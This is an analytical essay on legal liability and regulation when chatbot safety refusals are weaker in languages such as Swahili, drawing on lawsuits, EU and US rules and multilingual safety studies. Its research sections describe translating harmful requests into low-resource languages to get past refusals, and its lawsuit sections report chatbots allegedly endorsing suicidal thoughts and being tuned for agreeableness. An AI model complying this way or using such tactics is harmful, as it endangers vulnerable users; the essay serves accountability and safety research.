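State attorneys general can usually sue over a misleading claim without finding a customer who relied on it, so they are better placed than most users to bring a case about language. Suppose the deployer claims on its website that the chatbot "refuses requests for help with self-harm", without mentioning languages, but has tested this only in English. A reader could fairly take the claim to cover every language the chatbot answers in. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and testing only in English is a poor basis for a claim that also covers Swahili. The deployer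 could avoid the problem by naming the languages it has tested.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, not to services. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway rejected the argument, but lawyers disagree about how much she decided in doing so.

*Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds, Speech Protections Don't Apply* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported a ruling that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech and that Google is liable because of its involvement. The law firm Morrison Foerster also gave the ruling a broad headline, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, read it more narrowly, as treating the app as a product only if the defect arises from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within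 it.

The order supports Winston & Strawn's account. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and that they are split on whether social media platforms are products. She then separated complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from complaints about design, such as the lack of age checks and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She treated the app as a product only for claims based on its design, though she added that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Mealey's also overstates the other two points, because Conway left the speech question open and held only that the claims against Google could proceed.

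A lawyer for the Swahili speaker would therefore base the complaint on the chatbot's design, alleging that the deployer offered it in Swahili with a filter that works only in English. An allegation that the chatbot told the client how to hide self-injury would be a complaint about words. Another judge may not accept the distinction between design and words, since Conway's order does not bind other courts and a refusal safeguard exists only to control what the chatbot says.

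### Free speech and Section 230

Two further defences could defeat a claim even if the safeguard was inadequate. One relies on the First Amendment, which protects both speakers and people who want to receive speech. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the app's output, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its app to video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, since readers can get ideas from a text no matter what produced it.

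This defence may be harder for the deployer to use when the claim is about language. If the company trained its chatbot to refuse a request in English, it can hardly argue that it meant to express the opposite in Swahili. Users' right to receive information would still be an issue, especially if the answer contained facts anyone could find in a library.

The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content provided by others. The National Law Review expects AI companies to try it. Social media companies have used it successfully against claims about their users' posts, and plaintiffs have responded by challenging the platforms' design. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot can also make a simpler argument, that the company's own system wrote the answer. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had only quoted a Swahili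 web page.

### The lawsuits now under way

Since *Garcia*, most of the litigation has concerned OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", which raises the same dispute as in *Garcia*.

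On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced lawsuits against OpenAI. The states filed separately but share counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse the company of hurting children and misleading adults about safety, Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the states allege OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

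In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. A public nuisance claim might suit cases of misuse by translation, because the state would not have to show that the victim was a customer.

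News and legal accounts of these suits mention no allegation that a safeguard was weaker in one language than in another, but the cases could still matter a great deal to the Swahili speaker. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, a design claim about Swahili becomes much harder to make. If the cases go to trial, the companies may have to hand over test results that could show which languages they tested.

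### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will settle some of the questions US courts are still arguing about. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software, even if people use it over the internet without installing it. But its recitals (the explanatory text before the binding articles) exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so a version of the dispute about content and design may reappear in Europe.

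The new rules may still cover a chatbot that was already on sale before that date. According to the recitals, a product that changes substantially through a software update counts as newly placed on the market at the time of the change. A deployer that replaced its model in 2027 would probably be covered, though companies will argue about which updates are substantial.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, how the company presents it, and the specific needs of the group of users it is intended for. According to the recitals, the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product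 safe.

These rules seem fairly favourable to a Swahili speaker living in Europe. Writing to a multilingual chatbot in Swahili is a foreseeable use, and an "English only" notice would not excuse the deployer. The deployer would reply that the public cannot expect equal safety in every language. Where national law allows, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the published tests make that defence difficult.

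The directive also makes the case easier to prove. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. A record of the Swahili conversation, together with a refusal of the same request in English, might well be enough. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

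- The company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

Once the product counts as defective, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the product is technically complex. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

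If a company never tested in Swahili, the first presumption would not help the claimant, because the company cannot disclose results that do not exist. The claimant would have to rely on technical complexity or on the conversation itself. A company that tested and found a problem is in some ways worse off than one that never tested, at least until it fixes the problem.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped plan would have to claim under another law.

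Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot sue a deployer under the directive itself. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Anyone relying on these rules needs to check the relevant country's law.

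### Meta and the war in Ethiopia

The closest litigation to the Swahili problem is about Facebook. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya. They allege that Facebook spread incitement during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and that Meta did too little to remove it.

Meareg and Tekle's *Petition* (2022) describes the killing of Meareg's father, a chemistry professor. On October 9 and 10, 2021, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers published posts that identified him as Tigrayan, linked him to the rebels and named his neighbourhood. Meareg reported the first post on October 14. Gunmen killed his father outside the family home on November 3. Meta replied on November 11 that it had removed the post for breaking its rules, but the post was still online over a year later.

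Meta had staff for the relevant languages. According to the petition, a centre in Nairobi handled posts worldwide in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Swahili and several other languages. The complaint is that there were too few moderators and that they had only seconds for each decision. The news site Kenyans.co.ke describes a further allegation that Meta failed to take reasonable care in training its algorithms to identify dangerous posts and in hiring people to cover the centre's languages. This is very close to a negligence claim about a refusal safeguard. A list of supported languages is weak evidence that a safeguard was adequate, since Amharic would have been on Meta's list despite these alleged failures.

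Amnesty International, which has joined the case as an interested party, cites internal documents showing that Meta had too few moderators who spoke local languages. Meta has disputed the general charge, saying in a statement quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (2022) that it employed people with local knowledge and was developing its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The petitioners want the court to order Meta to hire enough moderators with the necessary language skills and to create a $1.6 billion fund for victims (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

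In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya has so far ruled only that the case can go ahead, not on whether Meta did anything wrong. Meta argued that it is an American company, that Kenya's constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to California. The judge refused to strike out the petition because it concerned decisions that moderators had allegedly made in Kenya. He also found that it raised questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges, including whether there is intentional algorithmic bias and discriminatory AI "for different geographical regions".

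*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in court on November 12, 2026, for Meta's objections to new evidence. Nearly four years after the petition, the court has yet to hear the main arguments.

If it does reach them, the discrimination claim could be the most useful part for chatbot users. A negligence court would decide whether a safeguard in Amharic was good enough. Under the discrimination claim, a gap between languages would itself be evidence, because the issue is whether Meta treated African users worse than others. The analogy is limited because Facebook's users wrote the posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers, and because the petition compares regions more than languages. The Nairobi centre also gave the court a reason to hear the case, so a chatbot company with no staff or contractors in Kenya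 would have a stronger argument that a Swahili speaker there should sue somewhere else.

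## What regulators require language by language

Regulators have asked companies about individual languages more directly than courts have, though mostly about social media posts rather than chatbot answers. Some rules require a company to report how well a safeguard works, and others require the safeguard to meet a standard. A company can comply with a reporting rule by accurately reporting that its safeguard works poorly.

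| Rule | What it requires by language | Standard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, reports | Moderators and accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, risk assessments | Attention to the linguistic side of each risk | Effective mitigation, with no figure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing explicit, but data must suit the place of use | "Appropriate" accuracy |
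| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Nothing explicit | Acceptable risk, by criteria the developer sets |
| UK Online Safety Act codes | Attention to users' languages when staffing moderation | None |
| Australian transparency notices | Whatever the regulator asks | None |
| California's SB 53 | A list of supported languages | None |

### The European reporting template

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines.

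Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Article 42, which Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations* reproduces, also requires very large platforms to report how many people they devote to moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages, their qualifications and language skills, and how accurate the automated systems are in each language.

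The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced companies' own reporting formats with a common template, and the first reports to use it came out in February 2026. To count as having enough expertise in a language, a moderator only needs to understand it at level B2 on the European scale, roughly upper intermediate. A moderator who reads German, French and English counts once in each of those rows but only once in the total, so the rows can add up to far more people than the company has.

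For automated systems, the template requires three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The other two are

precision = correct removals / all removals

recall = correct removals / all posts that broke the rules.

Low precision means that a system removes many innocent posts. Low recall means that it misses many harmful ones.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) studied the first reports from eight social media platforms. Across all languages, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. Accuracy can be this high while recall is low if few posts break the rules. Suppose a platform carries a million posts and 1,000 of them break the rules. A filter with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of these and wrongly remove about 22 other posts.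 It would miss 480 harmful posts but still be right about 99.95% of all posts, which rounds to an accuracy of 1.00.

For a chatbot, the counterpart of recall is the share of harmful requests it refuses. A deployer could report high accuracy in Swahili simply because nearly all Swahili requests are harmless, even if the chatbot refused few of the harmful ones. A useful report would give the unsafe-response rate and the share of harmless requests refused in each language.

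### What the platforms reported

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) is optimistic, as far as languages are concerned, in presenting the new format as an easy way to compare platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. LinkedIn covered 22 according to one passage of the study, but another lists it among the platforms that reported by country instead. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube also reported by country, and Pinterest did neither.

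Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content, and a chatbot company might say the same. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, because Belgium has three official languages and a Swahili speaker in Berlin would simply be counted under Germany.

A breakdown by language matters most for small languages, because they barely affect the overall figure. Suppose 2% of the harmful posts on a platform are in Maltese, and the filter catches 10% of them and 95% of those in other languages. Its overall recall is still about 93%.

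Kroet (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok still claimed to cover at least one official language of every member state, which can be true because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland. A deployer could make the same kind of claim about a chatbot it had tested only in English.

The new staffing figures also have problems. X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta's figures for some languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, include people who also work on content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as working without regard to language and did not explain what that meant.

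The template does not include Swahili. It also leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, although each has a great many speakers in the EU. The DSA uses an existing list from EU law, so nobody has to decide which languages a service serves. That makes the duty easy to check, but the list reflects which countries have joined the EU, not who uses the product. The gaps may be wider outside Europe. According to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, languages that X's moderators do not cover account for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official.

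### Harm that nobody counted

Most of the figures that the DSA requires describe what a platform removed, and they cannot show what it missed. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute illustrates this with Meta's removals of nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level but the number that succeeded more than doubled, so Meta had probably removed more innocent posts. These figures do not show how many posts that broke the rules stayed up.

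The same is true of the almost 50 million moderation decisions that platforms reversed in two years, according to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal. A chatbot user may complain about an unhelpful refusal, but someone who asked for harmful instructions and got them is unlikely to complain.

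Davy wants platforms to publish precision and recall, and the template now requires both. Davy also considers the accuracy figures that platforms had published under the DSA essentially meaningless, and the template does not fully solve that problem. To estimate recall, a company has to have people check a sample of the posts its system left alone. In a small language, it would need enough competent speakers to do this. The template lets the company choose its method and only requires it to describe that method. TikTok reported a recall of 0.94 and Facebook reported 0.52, but TikTok does not necessarily catch more. Facebook may have searched harder for what it missed, or left more of the work to human moderators.

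The Commission's public database of moderation decisions doesn't fill the gap either. Platforms must submit an entry whenever they remove or restrict something, so the database excludes posts they missed. The field for the content's language is optional. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million entries, lists the lack of language-specific data among the database's main limitations.

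### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply with the extra duties, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the deadline in January 2027.

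Article 42 requires the breakdown by language only from very large platforms, and the template marks the relevant rows accordingly. Because of the label, OpenAI will probably not have to report ChatGPT's accuracy in Maltese, even though Facebook has to. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, however, lists moderators' language skills among what search engines must report, but it carries a notice that it does not interpret the law.

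It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, while most people know ChatGPT mainly as a chat window that may not search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search.

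Even if the reporting duty covered the whole product, it might not cover refusals. The DSA defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, so refusing to write it is not obviously moderation. A filter that blocks the user's request fits the definition better.

The duty to assess risks looks more promising. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to examine how their services could harm, for example, minors or people's mental health, and to take specific regional or linguistic aspects into account. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. If OpenAI assessed the risk of self-harm conversations using English tests alone,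 it would have trouble showing that it had considered the linguistic aspects. Neither article limits these aspects to official languages, so Swahili might count, although the drafters were probably thinking mainly of differences between member states.

The same duties can apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service. The invented chatbot's deployer presumably has far fewer than 45 million EU users, so the stricter rules would not apply to it.

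### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves. Under the Act, a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is a "provider", and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer screening job applicants, is a "deployer".

The EU AI Act's closest provisions to a language requirement apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires training and testing data to reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for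 specific groups of people.

None of these articles mentions language. But a provider would find it hard to argue that a tool for screening Maltese job applications suits its setting if it had tested the tool only in English. The argument for testing the tool in Swahili is weaker unless the provider intends it for people who write in that language.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both backed a new date of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring. On that timetable, no provider has to meet the duties yet. Most consumer chatbots would not be covered anyway, because general conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses.

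A separate part of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. Its duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health or security, for example. This part of the Act does not specify which languages to test in.

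### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter does not require developers to test in particular languages or to report results by language. It does require safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards). It also requires testers to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Translating a request into a language such as Swahili is one way to jailbreak a model, so a developer that never tried it would struggle to show that its tests matched what an attacker can do. This is an interpretation of general wording, and the Commission could reasonably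 accept tests in a sample of languages.

The Code is much less helpful to users who come to harm in their own language. Developers must always examine four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but a chatbot that discusses self-harm with one Swahili speaker does not clearly pose a systemic risk. The case would be stronger if the same weakness affected millions of people. Developers also set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, so even a signatory that measured a large gap between languages could conclude that it had met them.

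### Britain and Australia

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of recommended measures, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the corresponding duties. The codes recommend that larger or riskier services that carry users' posts consider which languages their British users need, as identified in their own risk assessments, when they staff and equip moderation. These services do not have to publish error rates for those languages or keep errors below any level.

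The Act also covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that it applies to chatbots that search several websites or let users share what they generate with one another. A chatbot that only talks privately with each user can fall largely outside the Act, and the government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send a company a legal notice with detailed questions about how it meets the government's basic safety expectations. Some notices have asked which languages human moderators work in. In answers that eSafety published in October 2023, Twitter reported 12 languages and TikTok more than 70. The expectations are not enforceable, but a company that fails to answer a notice properly can face a penalty. eSafety fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 over its answers to one notice.

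eSafety has also used these notices on chatbots. In October 2025 it sent them to four providers of AI companions, including Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, and asked how they protect children from harms such as conversations about self-harm. Nothing prevents it from asking for refusal rates in Vietnamese or Arabic as well. A notice like that could produce useful evidence without a new law, but a company whose answer revealed a large gap would not break the expectations in any way that eSafety could punish.

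### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the languages a new frontier model supports when they release it, along with details such as its intended uses. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the law does not require them to break the results down by language.

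This writes the declared test into law, so a language counts as served if the provider says it is. The law specifies no consequence for leaving Swahili off the list. Including Swahili could matter more, because a user could cite the list as a public statement that the model works in Swahili. However, "supported" does not necessarily mean that anyone tested the model's refusals in that language.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers. Legal summaries of the two laws do not mention safety results broken down by language. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer's framework promised tests in certain languages, an auditor could probably check whether the developer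 had run them.

SB 243, a less prominent California law also in force since January 2026, may help the Swahili speaker more. It covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. The operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue. The law does not mention languages, so it has no exception for Swahili. A user could argue that a protocol that works only in English does not meet the requirement for someone who writes in Swahili. The operator would answer that the law requires it only to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee that it works. The user would also have to show that the hypothetical chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

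### When the reported figure is bad

YouTube's first report on the new template gave a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which on the usual definition means that its automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 posts that broke the rules. The figure may reflect an unusual method of calculation, since YouTube reported almost perfect recall for advertisements. Even if the figure is right, the reporting rules do not require YouTube to improve its recall. To require that, the Commission would have to use the separate duty to reduce risks and argue that such a low figure shows that YouTube's measures are ineffective.

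A bad figure can still count against a deployer in court, because it shows the deployer knew about the problem. This gives deployers a reason not to measure, as disclosure under the EU Product Liability Directive does. Reporting duties can counter that incentive, but only for the languages they name.

Vague standards, such as those requiring "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" mitigation, can cover Swahili without naming it, but nobody can tell in advance whether an unsafe-response rate of 6% would meet them. They are also probably too general to support the compliance defence that succeeded in *Ramirez*.

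## What tests in many languages have found

In most published tests, AI models give harmful answers more often in at least some other languages than in English. The difference ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty, and some models do worst in English. In the invented case, the Swahili speaker's lawyer and the deployer's lawyer could each find a study that helps their side, so a judge would need to know what each study measured.

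### The first results

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of the requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* gives a failure rate below 15% for high-resource languages.

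The 79% is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of several low-resource languages, not the failure rate in a typical one. If a chatbot answers 30% of harmful requests in each of four languages, and the failures are unrelated, then 76% of requests will succeed in at least one of the four. The 79% is therefore a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can do, but it greatly overstates the risk to a person who writes in only one of those languages.

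Deng and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody is trying to get round the safeguard. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. Results also depended on the subject. ChatGPT did notably worse in Bengali than in other languages on questions about weapons, and worse in Thai on questions about drugs. A language's average score can therefore hide poor performance on the subject at issue in a lawsuit.

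Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, compared nine high-resource languages with ten low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. In the low-resource languages, the models gave harmful answers more often and, on a separate measure, followed instructions less often. A model can therefore be worse at both refusing and understanding requests in the same language.

These early results are poor evidence about a chatbot on sale in late 2026, because developers have since replaced the models several times. Later figures are often lower, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which reports a small test of an open Llama model, found an unsafe-response rate of zero in English and 9.3% across five other languages.

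### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest recent test, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), covered ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests that a model had answered safely in English, the average share that got an unsafe answer after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

This rate is different from the language gap. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 80 of them in English. In Swahili it gives harmful answers to 20 of those 80, and to 12 of the 20 it had answered in English. Migone's method gives 20/80, or 25%. The share of all requests that get harmful answers is 20% in English and 32% in Swahili, so the language gap is 12 points.

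The conditional rate can be high even if there is no gap between languages. If a chatbot refused four out of five harmful requests in both languages, more or less at random, a fifth of the requests it refused in English would get a harmful answer in Swahili, simply because the attacker had a second try. Asking again in English would work equally well. The conditional rate suits cases of misuse by translation, since an attacker is likely to switch languages after a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that Swahili speakers get less protection than English speakers.

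Migone also tried three ways of conditioning on safety in English, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although their answers stayed the same. A likely reason is that conditioning can cause models to be graded on different requests. A model that refuses almost everything in English is graded on the hard requests too, while a laxer model is graded only on the requests it refused. A plaintiff trying to show that a competitor had a safer model should not rely on one ranking of this kind.

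Poor translation is another difficulty. Most models were weakest in the same few language families, but this pattern could not be separated from the effects of poor translation, so it may partly reflect the translation software. The differences between models in this pattern remained after every check Migone applied.

Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual evaluation services to AI developers, names Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company had already publicised what appears to be the same test, with the same number of models and languages, and its 2025 press release named David Harper, one of its data scientists, as lead author. The company benefits if the gaps between languages look large, and a deployer's lawyer would point this out. To Migone's credit, the 2026 paper discloses the unstable rankings and the translation problem, which the company's marketing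 does not mention.

For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took requests covering 14 kinds of harm from existing English test sets and translated them by machine, with some human checks. An automated grader then labelled more than 210,000 answers, from about 266 requests per model in each language. The unsafe-response rate was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in other languages than in English for the most vulnerable models, about 15 points higher for a middle group and 6 to 9 points higher for a third. The difference was less than 6 points for the last group, but only because those models were already unsafe in English.

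Two of the company's findings are relevant to the hypothetical chatbot. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Self-harm was among the best-protected subjects in English, but the unsafe rates for those subjects were in some cases four or five times as high in the other languages as in English.

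### Tests in African languages

Some researchers have tested fewer languages with requests that local speakers wrote or corrected. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 requests in each language. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

A court should treat those rates with caution. Faruna counted refusals with a program that looked for English phrases such as "I can't". If the model refused a Yoruba request in Yoruba, the program could record that it had complied. The program also counted very short answers as refusals, so it could record refusals that had not happened. The requests differed in framing as well as language, because the English ones were blunt while the others set the same harmful aim in a local cultural context. Faruna reports that Gemini also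 refused requests with this kind of context at high rates in English, but gives no figures. With 14 requests, a single answer changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

There is also a slip in the arithmetic. Faruna defines the loss of refusals as

1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English).

For Igala this is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published value of 0.55 is just 90% minus 35%. The error is minor, but an expert witness who relied on the published figure would have to explain it under cross-examination.

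The individual answers are more persuasive than the rates. Faruna documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages and says that no English request produced anything similar. Four examples are good evidence that Gemini sometimes fails, but they can't establish how often.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question and then wrote a second version adapted to local life. The researchers tested four small open models, mainly by measuring what happened inside them, because they considered AI judges too unreliable in these languages to produce a trustworthy unsafe-response rate.

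Their method resembles that of Aziz and colleagues. Let r be the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests in English, and let s be the same difference in, say, Hausa. They calculated

retained signal = (r · s) / (r · r) × 100%,

where the dot measures how far two differences point the same way. The result is 100% if harmful requests in Hausa push the activations as far in the English refusal direction as English ones do. It is zero if they do not push in that direction at all, and negative if they push the opposite way.

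The retained signal was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. In Mistral, the figure for Swahili was about −7%, so a deployer's choice of underlying model could make a great difference to Swahili speakers. The adaptation to local life had no consistent effect.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was about 1%, which they interpret as a failure to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That interpretation is too strong, because a model can refuse in words not on the researchers' list. As they acknowledge, garbled text and sudden switches to another language can also lower the probability. Native speakers who read the models' answers found a lot of both, but they also found that Mistral had complied with a harmful request in coherent,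 grammatical Swahili. That answer resembles the invented case, and poor command of the language does not explain it.

### Models that do worse in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) complicates the usual account. The Stanford team used the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had prepared in ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them under four settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent every request to each configuration ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses.

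The unsafe-response rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. The count of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because one model can appear four times. With a single configuration per model, English had the highest rate in 6 out of 16.

Grok had the largest reversal, with a rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Most of the models were small, cheap versions from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

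The team repeated the test with part of XSafety, another set of harmful requests, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT models had replaced eight of Grok in that group. Whether a particular model appears safer or less safe in English may therefore depend on which requests the testers chose.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and found that English was the safest for open models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet.

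Nobody has explained the reversal. The requests were written in English, so they may work best in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because the pattern reappeared in XSafety, whose makers translated it differently. But both sets contain translations, so the XSafety result doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

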